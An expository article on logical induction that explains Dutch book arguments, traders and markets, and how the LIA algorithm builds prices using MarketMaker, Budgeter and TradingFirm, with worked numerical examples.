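# How logical inductors are constructed, and what they believe before they converge

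## What a logical inductor is

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against them at limited risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016) to describe reasonable belief for someone who has the axioms of a theory but has not yet worked out everything that follows from them. Mathematicians, for example, hold views about the Riemann hypothesis without a proof, and a new theorem about the gaps between primes can make them more confident of the twin prime conjecture without settling it.

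### Logical omniscience

A person can be unsure what a computer will print for two reasons. They may know the program but not the input, such as when an unseen coin toss decided it. Only observation can then help, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a belief after observing. Or they may know both the program and the input but not have done the calculation. If the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, they can find the answer by thinking alone.

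Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty that thinking alone could remove. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then φ can be proved in arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies φ, and anyone who obeys the law must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to "not φ", so φ must have probability 0. Before calculating the digit, it is natural to give φ a probability of one in ten, but this breaks the law whether φ is true or false. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good recognised it in 1950.

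A weaker version of the probability axioms doesn't avoid this for anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and logic. Versions differ over which sentences must have probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives one that covers only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, and another that covers all logical truths. Under the first, a person may doubt "if 1+1=2, then φ", since it is not a tautology. But if Pr(A) = 1 and Pr(if A then B) = 1, then Pr(B) must also be 1. Logicians can set out the axioms of arithmetic and logic so that every proof is a finite chain of such steps, so anyone certain of those axioms must be certain of every theorem.

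Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains this using models, the structures in which the axioms hold. Probabilities that obey all the laws can represent uncertainty about which model of arithmetic contains the true natural numbers, but not about a digit of π, because a provable statement is true in every model.

### The Dutch book argument

The classical defence of the probability laws, used by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is an argument about betting. In this argument, a person's probability for a sentence is the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain will pay $1.20 for the two tickets and collect $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The argument concludes that people whose probabilities break the laws are irrational,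 because they are open to a Dutch book and being open to one is a mark of irrationality.

Eells observed in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that a bookmaker who knows no more about matters of fact than the victim can construct the bets, given enough skill in logic and mathematics. But a limited reasoner is short of that skill. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and a person sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit gains 90 cents in every logically possible world. This is a Dutch book by de Finetti's standard, so under that standard the seller is irrational for not having computed π far enough.

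Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, quotes the complaint that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know it is false, and a person can know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. Only sentences that the person knows are true must have probability 1. In the revised betting argument, the bookmaker is not allowed to know more than the victim about logic or the world.

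Eells agreed that the axioms needed weakening but thought that this went too far. If the bookmaker knows only what the victim knows, the bookmaker cannot exploit an inconsistency the victim has not noticed, so the theory requires only that people not be knowingly inconsistent. Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's proposal to require omniscience about propositional logic only, because it would require people to recognise tautologies of any length but allow them to doubt "for all x, if Fx then Fx". He suggested instead that rationality should require people to recognise simple logical facts but not complex ones, though he did not say how to measure complexity.

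### Prices, worlds and traders

Garrabrant and his co-authors took up the suggestion by limiting the computing power of the bookmaker. Their setting divides time into days. On day n the reasoner publishes a *price* for each sentence φ, a rational number P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, and must buy or sell shares of φ at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so P_n(φ) = 0.5 means that shares change hands at 50 cents. A market is the whole computable sequence of these price lists, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. The point of making the reasoner write everything down is to separate what it has already worked out from what it could work out with more time. (Most people know at once that 1+1 is even. With fourteen ones in the sum they have to stop and count.)

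A *deductive process* supplies proved facts. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. The standard example starts from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and lets D_n be the set of all theorems with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof takes 5,000 characters then appears on day 5,000. The reasoner's task is to give such a theorem a sensible price long before that day.

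A *plausible world* on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in D_n true. If D_n contains "φ or ψ" and nothing else that bears on φ or ψ, three of the four ways to assign truth values to the pair are allowed. If "not φ" appears on a later day, only worlds with φ false and ψ true remain. The test is deliberately restricted to propositional logic, because finding deeper contradictions takes work that a limited reasoner could not do. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3 may contradict arithmetic, but it stays plausible until propositional logic alone rules it out from the sentences proved so far.

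A *trader* is a strategy for betting against the market. For each day, it specifies how many shares of each of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a function of all prices through that day. The function must be continuous, which makes it possible to find prices even though the trades depend on them. One simple trader compares φ with "not not φ" and, if their prices differ by δ, buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5. Since the two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, the holdings cancel and the trader keeps a cent. A trader is *efficient* if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

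A trader's *net worth* is its cash plus the value of its shares, and the value of the shares depends on the world that one uses to assess them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader is out of pocket by $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. It also owes $1 on every share it has sold whose sentence turns out true. Before the deductive process has said anything about these sentences, four assessments are possible:

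| Truth values in the world | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 true, Goldbach true | $4 − $1 = $3 | $0.53 |
| 1+1=2 true, Goldbach false | $4 | $1.53 |
| 1+1=2 false, Goldbach true | −$3 − $1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| 1+1=2 false, Goldbach false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Once "1+1=2" appears in the deductive process, the two worlds with negative totals are no longer plausible. The trader's total is then positive in every plausible world, although nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture.

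### Exploitation and the criterion

Let T_i be the cash and shares that a trader acquires on day i. The trader's net worth on day n in a world W is the value of T_1 + … + T_n in W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of its net worths, across all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share of it each day, and the deductive process first outputs "1+1=2" on day 100. Through day 99, the shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader loses 50 cents a day, for a total of $49.50. From day 100 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader's net worth is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the proof had taken longer, the temporary loss would have been larger,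 but the trader would still exploit the market because its losses are bounded after any finite wait.

A trader can profit even if none of the sentences it holds is ever proved. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". (The simplest such pair is an undecidable sentence and its negation.) A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. After "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares together are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even if the process never decides φ or ψ. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase and exploit the market. The definition therefore constrains how the prices of sentences relate to each other, even when no proof will ever settle those sentences.

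The floor has to hold in every plausible world, but the profit may grow in only some of them. For example, a trader might buy one share of an undecidable sentence each day, at 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, and its net worth would grow without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation, although the trader may never be able to collect the profit.

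A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, presents the criterion as a weakened ban on Dutch books. A reasoner can lose 90 cents to a bookmaker who has computed one digit of π, lose the same amount on each of a thousand other digits, and still meet the criterion. The reasoner breaches it only if a strategy that runs in polynomial time makes winnings that grow without bound. Polynomial time is a limit chosen for convenience. A stricter limit on the traders, such as a running time proportional to n², would give what Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber" inductors, which need less computation.

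Like Eells's proposal, the criterion relies on computational complexity, but it classifies trading strategies, whereas he wanted to classify logical facts. An instruction to buy "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" every day takes almost no computing to carry out, however hard the digit was to find. So for any single theorem, some efficient trader bets on it, and the market cannot underprice it by a fixed amount forever, though it can do so for a very long time. Computational difficulty matters for infinite sequences of sentences, where a trader has only polynomial time to find a new bet each day.

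### The criterion and the algorithm

The logical induction criterion is a property of infinite sequences of prices. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that has this property. There are many, since changing the prices of a logical inductor on finitely many days, for example, produces another. The term "logical induction" makes it easy to confuse the criterion with *LIA*, which is one algorithm whose prices meet it. Yuan's summary lists the criterion, its consequences and the existence of an algorithm that satisfies it as separate contributions.

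A theorem derived from the criterion holds for every logical inductor, but a fact about LIA, such as its running time or the price it gives some sentence on day 10, may depend on how LIA is constructed. For example, LIA gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any one day, which the criterion does not require.

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that *for any deductive process, there exists a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to that process.* This is not obvious, because there are infinitely many efficient traders, and each may react to the prices that are supposed to defeat it. Every theory whose axioms a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic, therefore has a computable logical inductor. They prove the theorem by constructing LIA.

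Garrabrant and colleagues also argue that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is, because so much follows from it. Their paper collects seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed LIA to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and derived ten more, including calibration and logical consistency in the limit. No method of this sort can have one of the remaining five, because no computable procedure whose limiting probabilities are consistent can also become certain of every universal statement as it sees more and more of that statement's instances. LIA also lacks efficiency, another of the five, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and cannot decide which questions deserve thought. Its good properties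 hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how soon they set in.

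## How one day's probabilities are set

LIA sets each day's prices with a component Garrabrant and colleagues call *MarketMaker*. MarketMaker takes a trader and the prices from all earlier days, and outputs prices for today at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out true. LIA applies it to a trader assembled from many efficient ones, but the method is the same for any trader. It is easiest to follow for a trader that bets on a single sentence.

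### A sentence about its own price

Arithmetic can express statements about the outputs of computer programs, and a market is the output of a program, so some sentence χ states that χ's own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. If the market sets a price of 30 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid 30 cents for a share worth $1. If the market sets a price of 70 cents, χ is false, and the trader has received 70 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. A similar sentence exists for every later day. A trader that placed a new bet each time the deductive process settled the last one would never risk more than 50 cents, and its winnings would grow without limit, so no market could meet the logical induction criterion.

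The difficulty comes from the jump in the trader's strategy at 50 cents. Suppose the same trader bets on an ordinary sentence φ. At any price below 50 cents, it gains more than 50 cents if φ is true. At 50 cents or above, it gains at least 50 cents if φ is false, so no price is safe whether φ turns out true or false. χ differs only in that its truth value always favours the trader.

For this reason Garrabrant and colleagues require the number of shares to vary continuously with the prices. A continuous strategy can come close to the one above. For example, a trader might buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one share at any price from 51 cents, and buy 100(0.5 − p) shares at a price p in between. The order then shrinks steadily from one share to none at 50 cents, and turns into a sale above that. If the market sets the price at exactly 50 cents, χ is false, but the trader holds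 no shares of it and gains nothing. Narrowing the band to a hundredth of a cent changes nothing in this argument. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, since a trader whose orders cannot jump cannot react sharply to a tiny difference in price. (In the long run, a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents.)

To guarantee continuity, *Logical Induction* requires traders to write their orders as formulas built from the prices of sentences on this and earlier days, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the operation 1/max(1, x), which allows division but never by a number below 1. All such formulas are continuous. They also give rational results at rational prices, so a program can compute a trader's orders exactly at any rational prices it tries.

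### The fixed point lemma

Let T be a trader's strategy for day n, and let φ_1, …, φ_k be the sentences it trades. The prices of earlier days are already known, so the trade depends only on today's prices. MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0. Write V_i for today's price of φ_i, and T_i(V) for the number of shares of φ_i that the trader buys at the prices V, with a negative number for a sale. In a world W, let W_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. Each share bought gains W_i − V_i, so the gain from the day's whole trade is

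Σ_i T_i(V) · (W_i − V_i).

The fixed point lemma states that *there are prices V at which this gain is zero or negative in every world W*.

The proof uses a map that takes one list of prices to another. It adds to each price the number of shares that the trader buys at those prices, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

f(V)_i = max(0, min(1, V_i + T_i(V))).

If the trader buys 0.3 shares at 40 cents, the map moves that price to 70 cents. If it buys five shares, the map moves the price to $1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but the proof uses only the direction of the change. The possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and f is continuous because T is. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so there are prices V with f(V) = V.

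If the trader buys a sentence φ_i at those prices, the addition raises its price and the clipping must bring it back to where it started, which is possible only if the price was already 1. The trader therefore pays $1 for a share worth at most $1. If the trader sells φ_i, the same reasoning shows that the price is 0, so the trader receives nothing for a share on which it may owe $1. If it does neither, it gains nothing. No term of the sum is positive in any world, which proves the lemma.

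For a single sentence, the proof does not need Brouwer's theorem. If the trader buys at every price, it cannot profit at a price of 1, and if it sells at every price, it cannot profit at 0. Otherwise, because its order varies continuously with the price, there is a price at which it does not trade. With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so adjusting the prices one at a time may never end.

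Suppose a trader buys 0.8 − p shares of φ at price p, selling when p is above 0.8. The map takes every price p to p + (0.8 − p) = 0.8, so 0.8 is the only fixed point. If the trader buys three times as many shares, 3(0.8 − p), the fixed point is still 0.8, but applying the map repeatedly may not lead there. A price of 0.4 goes to 1, and 1 goes back to 0.4. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't give a way to find one, and there may be more than one. For example, a trader that buys p − 0.5 shares, and so buys when the price is high, produces fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, and cannot profit at any of them.

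### Searching for rational prices

A market's prices must be rational numbers that a program can compute, but a fixed point can be irrational. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares of φ at price p stops trading only when p is the square root of 0.5, or 0.7071…. At any rational price, it makes a small trade that gains something either if φ is true or if φ is false. MarketMaker allows such gains up to 2^−n on day n.

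The algorithm finds acceptable prices by exhaustive search through all the ways to give rational prices to the k sentences. For each candidate, it computes the trade and its gain under each of the 2^k ways to make the sentences true or false. It outputs the first candidate for which the largest of these gains is at most 2^−n. The search always ends. The largest gain is a continuous function of the prices, because it is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions, and it is at most 0 at a fixed point. It therefore stays below 2^−n at all prices close enough to the fixed point, and some of those prices are rational.

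On day 10, for instance, the limit is 1/1,024 of a dollar, or just under a tenth of a cent. At a price of 0.7, the trader in the last example buys 0.01 shares and gains 0.3 cents if φ is true, so MarketMaker rejects the price. It would accept a price of 0.707, where the trader's largest possible gain is below 0.005 cents. MarketMaker takes the first acceptable price it finds, which on early days can be far from the fixed point.

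The limit has to shrink because gains accumulate. If MarketMaker allowed a gain of one cent every day, a trader could gain a cent a day forever. With the shrinking limit, the trader's total gains are at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so its net worth stays below $1 on every day and in every world. Because its net worth is bounded above, the trader does not exploit the market. This holds even if the trader is not efficient.

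### Every truth assignment counts

The 2^k cases that MarketMaker checks include assignments that break the rules of logic, such as those in which φ and "not φ" are both true. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. Given a trader that buys 0.1 − p shares of "1+1=2" every day, it will set a price near 10 cents on day 1,000,000, long after the deductive process has output the sentence. Any information about mathematics in a logical inductor's prices must therefore come from the traders.

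For example, suppose a trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other. At a fixed point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1, which is the maximum, so the other sentence can't cost more and the two prices must be equal. MarketMaker uses no information that the sentences are equivalent to make their prices agree.

Checking the impossible cases as well brings the two prices closer together. When φ is priced at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". It gains one cent in every plausible world, but 11 cents under the assignment that makes φ true and "not not φ" false, because what it bought pays out and what it sold does not. If the prices differ by δ, the two gains are δ² and δ(1 + δ). On day 10, checking only the plausible worlds would allow the prices to differ by about 3 cents, while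 the full check allows only about a tenth of a cent.

### Two traders at once

Adding up the orders of several traders, each multiplied by a weight, gives another continuous strategy, so MarketMaker can handle the sum as if it were one trader. Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of φ and has weight 1/4, and another buys 0.2 − p shares and has weight 1/8. The combined order is

(0.8 − p)/4 + (0.2 − p)/8 = 0.225 − 0.375p,

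which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, the weighted order of the first trader is to buy 0.05 shares and that of the second is to sell 0.05. The price is an average of 0.8 and 0.2 in which the first trader counts twice as much as the second.

MarketMaker limits only the traders' combined gain. If φ is true, the first trader's weighted order gains 2 cents and the second's loses 2 cents. Suppose the two traders bet this way on a new sentence every day, and the deductive process proves each sentence the day after. The first trader then gains without limit and exploits the market, although the two traders' combined gain is zero. LIA therefore also has to limit how much each trader can lose, so that no trader in the group can exploit the market.

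### Defensive forecasting

The mathematics of MarketMaker is older than logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting*, published by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in 2005, presents the case of a single event as a game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S, Forecaster announces a probability p for the event, and Reality then decides whether it happens (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p), exactly what a trader gains from S(p) shares at price p. Forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from ever growing by choosing a p with S(p) = 0. If there is none, Forecaster chooses 1 when S is always positive and 0 when it is always negative.

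Vovk, Takemura and Shafer wanted to turn laws of probability into forecasting methods. For a law such as the law of large numbers, there is a betting strategy whose gains grow without limit whenever the forecasts and outcomes violate the law. If a forecaster keeps that strategy from gaining, the law holds whatever the outcomes are.

The forecasts are only as good as the betting strategies they are chosen to withstand. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a survey of the method, considers a test that compares only the average forecast with the frequency of the event. The resulting rule forecasts 1 if the event happened last time and 0 if it did not. After T rounds, the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency, but the individual forecasts are useless as probabilities. Vovk and colleagues get more sensible forecasts by mixing many strategies, each betting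 mainly when the forecast is close to a particular value. This ensures, for example, that about 30% of the events given a probability near 30% happen.

The sentence χ also has a counterpart in a sequence Philip Dawid described in 1985, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so no forecaster can be calibrated on it. Vovk and colleagues reply that defensive forecasts for this sequence approach 0.5. Some fall just below and some just above, and neither a continuous betting strategy nor an observer with finite precision can separate the two groups.

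*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) describes another way to deal with strategies that jump. The forecaster announces a probability distribution over forecasts that are close together, and one of them is drawn at random only after the outcome is fixed. If the draw is equally likely to select 49 or 50 cents, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise gains half a cent on average, whether or not the event happens. Moving the two forecasts closer together reduces this gain further. This method would not help with χ, because the truth of χ depends on the price drawn.

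*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, covers many events at once, with nearly the same proof as Garrabrant and his co-authors use. Its map adds Skeptic's bet to the list of forecasts and moves the result to the nearest permitted point. When the permitted points form a cube, this means clipping each coordinate, which gives the map f above. But Vovk and his colleagues proved only that suitable forecasts exist and left open how to compute them. With a single event, it is easy to find a price at which Skeptic does not bet. If Skeptic buys at one end of a range of prices and sells at the other, there is such a price in between, and the forecaster can approach it by repeatedly halving the range. Ten halvings were enough for Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in their experiments. There is no such simple rule for many sentences when the orders for each depend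 on the prices of the others. MarketMaker's search can compute acceptable prices in that case too, but extremely slowly.

Vovk credits the continuous version of the idea to Leonid Levin, who published it in different terms in 1976. Levin proved that some forecasts pass a universal test, which covers every test of a certain general kind. Vovk notes in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that Levin's ideal forecasts are not computable, whereas a single computable betting strategy leads to computable forecasts. Logical induction falls between these cases because its prices are computable but have to withstand every efficient trader.

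Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention defensive forecasting in their review of related work. They credit Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used a prediction market as a learning algorithm in 2012, and describe their own results as extending that idea to all the sentences of a formal language. This extension changes what it means to win, because a trader's net worth can differ between plausible worlds indefinitely. In defensive forecasting, Reality settles Skeptic's bet at the end of each round, so Skeptic's capital is always a single number.

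## How all efficient betting strategies are combined

MarketMaker keeps one trader's total gain below $1, but a logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. LIA merges them into a single trader and applies MarketMaker to it. The traders have to be merged so that if any efficient trader could win without limit, the merged trader would too.

### A list of every efficient trader

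The merger needs a list of all efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues build one with a trader for each pair of a Turing machine M (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) and a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients. On day n, the trader runs M on the input n for at most f(n) steps. If M finishes in time and outputs a valid strategy for day n, the trader follows it. Otherwise it makes no trade that day. The time limit avoids the need to test whether each program runs in polynomial time, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

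Every trader on the list is efficient, because the limit cuts off any calculation that takes too long. Every efficient trader is also on the list, because some program writes out its strategies within some polynomial number of steps, and the list includes that program with that polynomial as its limit. For example, a program that needs n³ steps on day n trades every day if its limit is n³. If its limit is n² + 1,000, it trades only through day 10, when it needs 1,000 steps and is allowed 1,100. The same trader appears infinitely often, with looser limits and in differently written programs, but the repetition does no harm.

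In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reading notes on the paper, IssaRice says the key point of the proof is that the time limit depends on the day. A fixed limit of a million steps would stop the program above after day 100.

Each trader on the list corresponds to a kind of error that prices might contain. One trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, so it profits when a market prices these equivalent sentences differently. Another trader might sell a share of each of two mutually exclusive sentences when their prices add up to more than $1. Most of the list is worthless, since it includes every program that bets foolishly or never writes a valid strategy. The list can be in any order that a program can generate.

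Trader k joins on day k, and LIA ignores its strategies for earlier days. So only n traders are active on day n, and together they trade finitely many sentences, as MarketMaker requires. Giving later traders less weight, which IssaRice asks about, would not be enough, because each day's order would still be an infinite sum. Trader k can still exploit the market after joining late, because the k − 1 days of trades it misses involve a finite number of shares, so missing them changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount in any world.

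### How a losing trader can hide a winning one

A weighted sum of the traders' orders is not enough, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains. Suppose the deductive process has output "1+1=2" by day 1. One trader buys a share of it every day at any price, another sells a share every day at any price, and both have weight 1/4. Their orders cancel, so MarketMaker accepts the first price it tries. If that is 60 cents, the price stays there forever, and the buyer exploits the market by gaining 40 cents a day.

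Reducing the seller's weight does not solve the problem. A seller with a weight of 1/4,000 still cancels the buyer if it sells 1,000 shares a day, and for any number of shares, the list includes a trader that sells that many.

Suppose the seller has a budget of $1 and loses 40 cents on each of the first two days. On day 3 it has 20 cents left, so it can afford to sell only half a share. MarketMaker still accepts a price of 60 cents that day, because the combined gain is 5 cents and the limit is 12.5 cents. The seller then stops, so from day 4 on the combined order is the buyer's alone. The buyer buys a quarter of a share at any price p and gains (1 − p)/4 dollars. MarketMaker allows a gain of at most 1/16 of a dollar on day 4, so the price must be at least 75 cents. By day 10 it must be above 99.6 cents.

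### Budgeter

*Budgeter* is the part of LIA that imposes such a limit on any trader. It takes a trader, a budget of b dollars and the market's past prices. For a world W, let N(W) be the trader's net worth in W after yesterday's trade, and let W(T_n) be what today's intended trade gains in W. Budgeter multiplies the whole trade by the smallest value that the expression

1 / max(1, −W(T_n) / (b + N(W)))

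takes in any world plausible today. The quantity b + N(W) is the money the trader has left in W, and −W(T_n) is what it stands to lose there. If the trader can afford the loss, or gains, the expression equals 1. If it stands to lose three times what it has, the expression equals 1/3.

IssaRice explains the choice of the smallest value with the example of a person who has $10. Alice says the person is about to lose $30, and Bob says $50. One of them is right, but the person does not know which. Cutting the bet to a fifth of its size limits the loss to $6 if Alice is right and $10 if Bob is. Cutting it to a third would be enough if Alice were right, but the person would lose $16.67 if Bob were.

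A second clause stops some traders completely. If the original trader's net worth on any day is −b or lower in a world plausible on that day, Budgeter replaces all its later trades with zero. Budgeter checks the net worth the trader would have had without any scaling. When it scales down a trade on day n, the original trade would have taken the trader below −b in some plausible world, so the clause applies from day n + 1. This answers IssaRice's question about whether the clause ever applies. Budgeter therefore scales down a trader on at most one day, after which the trader makes no more trades. The seller in the example follows this pattern on days 3 and 4.

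The scaled trade is still a continuous function of the prices on day n, because past net worths are already fixed and the formula uses only operations available to traders, including 1/max(1, x). MarketMaker can therefore handle budgeted traders like any others.

Budgeter has three properties:

1. If the original trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world on every day through n, Budgeter leaves the trade on day n unchanged.
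2. The budgeted trader's net worth never falls below −b in any plausible world.
3. If a trader exploits the market, its budgeted version also exploits it for some whole number b.

Property 1 holds because if the net worth after today's trade is above −b in W, today's loss in W is smaller than b + N(W). The expression then equals 1 in every plausible world.

For property 2, the budgeted and original traders make the same trades until the day Budgeter scales a trade down. On that day, the scaling limits the loss in each plausible world W to b + N(W), which leaves a net worth of at least −b. The budgeted trader makes no trades after that. The deductive process only rules worlds out, so every world that is plausible later was already plausible on that day, and the trader's net worth in it is still at least −b.

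Property 3 holds because an exploiting trader's net worth is bounded below. If b is larger than the greatest loss the trader ever faces, then by property 1 Budgeter changes nothing.

The necessary budget may be large. Consider again the trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day, and suppose the deductive process first outputs the sentence on day 100. With a budget of $10, the trader stops after day 20, because it would lose all $10 if its 20 shares turned out to be worthless. It gains $10 when the proof appears and nothing more, so it does not exploit the market. With a budget of $50 or more, it never has to stop, because the most it could lose is $49.50. The later the proof appears, the more money the trader needs, so no single budget is enough for every trader.

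Budgeter is also the only part of LIA that uses the deductive process. MarketMaker checks every truth assignment, including impossible ones, and a trader's program receives only the number of the day, though it can search for proofs itself within its time limit. A newly proved theorem affects prices by changing which traders can afford to bet. Suppose "1+1=2" is still unproved and costs 60 cents. A trader that buys one share a day loses 60 cents a day in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false, and a trader that sells one share a day loses 40 cents a day in those where it is true, so both use up their budgets. Once the sentence appears in D_n, only worlds in which it is true remain plausible. Any buyer with money left can then keep buying indefinitely, while every seller eventually runs out.

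### TradingFirm

*TradingFirm* merges the traders, using every whole-number budget for each of them. Let B_n(k, b) be the trade that trader k makes on day n if it joins on day k and has a budget of b dollars. TradingFirm's trade on day n is

F_n = Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · B_n(k, b),

where k and b both run through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Trader 1 with a budget of $1 has weight 1/4, trader 3 with a budget of $5 has weight 1/256, and all the weights add up to 1.

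The formula has infinitely many terms, but it reduces to a finite sum that a program can compute. Traders numbered above n have not joined yet, so they contribute nothing. Each of the first n traders still has infinitely many budgets, but the terms with large budgets can be combined. A trader's orders are formulas built from prices between 0 and 1, so a program can calculate a limit on their size that holds at all possible prices. For example, the limit for a product is the product of the limits for its factors. From these limits, the program can calculate a whole number C that is more than any of the first n traders could have lost by day n. By property 1, Budgeter leaves a trader unchanged if its budget is above C, so all versions of trader k with budgets above C make the same trade. Their weights add up to 2^(−k−C), so a single term with that weight can replace them.

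If an efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result *Trading Firm Dominance*, and it depends on one inequality. For every trader k, budget b, day n and world W plausible on day n,

W(F_1 + … + F_n) ≥ 2^(−k−b) · W(B_1(k, b) + … + B_n(k, b)) − 2.

The left side is TradingFirm's net worth in W, which is the weighted sum of the net worths of all the budgeted traders. The first term on the right is the contribution of trader k with budget b. By property 2, a trader with a budget of b dollars can never be down by more than b, so it reduces the sum by at most b · 2^(−k−b). The table gives these largest possible reductions in dollars:

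| | Budget $1 | Budget $2 | Budget $3 | All budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 1/2 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/64 | 1/4 |
| All traders | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2 |

Trader 1 can cost TradingFirm at most $1 across all its budgets, trader 2 at most 50 cents, trader 3 at most 25 cents, and so on, for a total of at most $2. So the other traders can reduce TradingFirm's net worth by no more than $2, however badly they do, which proves the inequality.

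The weights have to shrink quickly as the budget b grows. Weights proportional to 1/b² would have a finite sum, but a trader with budget b could still cost TradingFirm an amount proportional to b · 1/b² = 1/b. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the total possible loss would have no limit.

If an efficient trader exploits the market, it appears on the list as trader k for some k. It still exploits the market if it joins on day k, and by property 3 it does so with some budget b. Its net worth under that budget has no upper bound across all days and plausible worlds. All the traders together can lose at most $2, so TradingFirm's net worth is always at least 2^(−k−b) times that trader's net worth, minus $2. The fraction 2^(−k−b) is the same every day, so TradingFirm's net worth has no upper bound either. It also never falls below −$2, so TradingFirm exploits the market.

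### The complete algorithm

LIA alternates between TradingFirm and MarketMaker. On day n, TradingFirm uses the prices of days 1 to n − 1 to work out the strategy F_n. MarketMaker takes this strategy and the same past prices and finds prices for day n:

LIA_n = MarketMaker_n(F_n, LIA_1, …, LIA_(n−1)).

F_n is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at any prices, so TradingFirm can output it before MarketMaker sets today's prices.

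On day 1, there are no past prices and TradingFirm consists of trader 1 alone. If trader 1's program fails to write a valid strategy in time, every sentence has a price of 0. Trader 2 joins on day 2, and MarketMaker must then find prices at which the two traders' combined order gains at most 25 cents.

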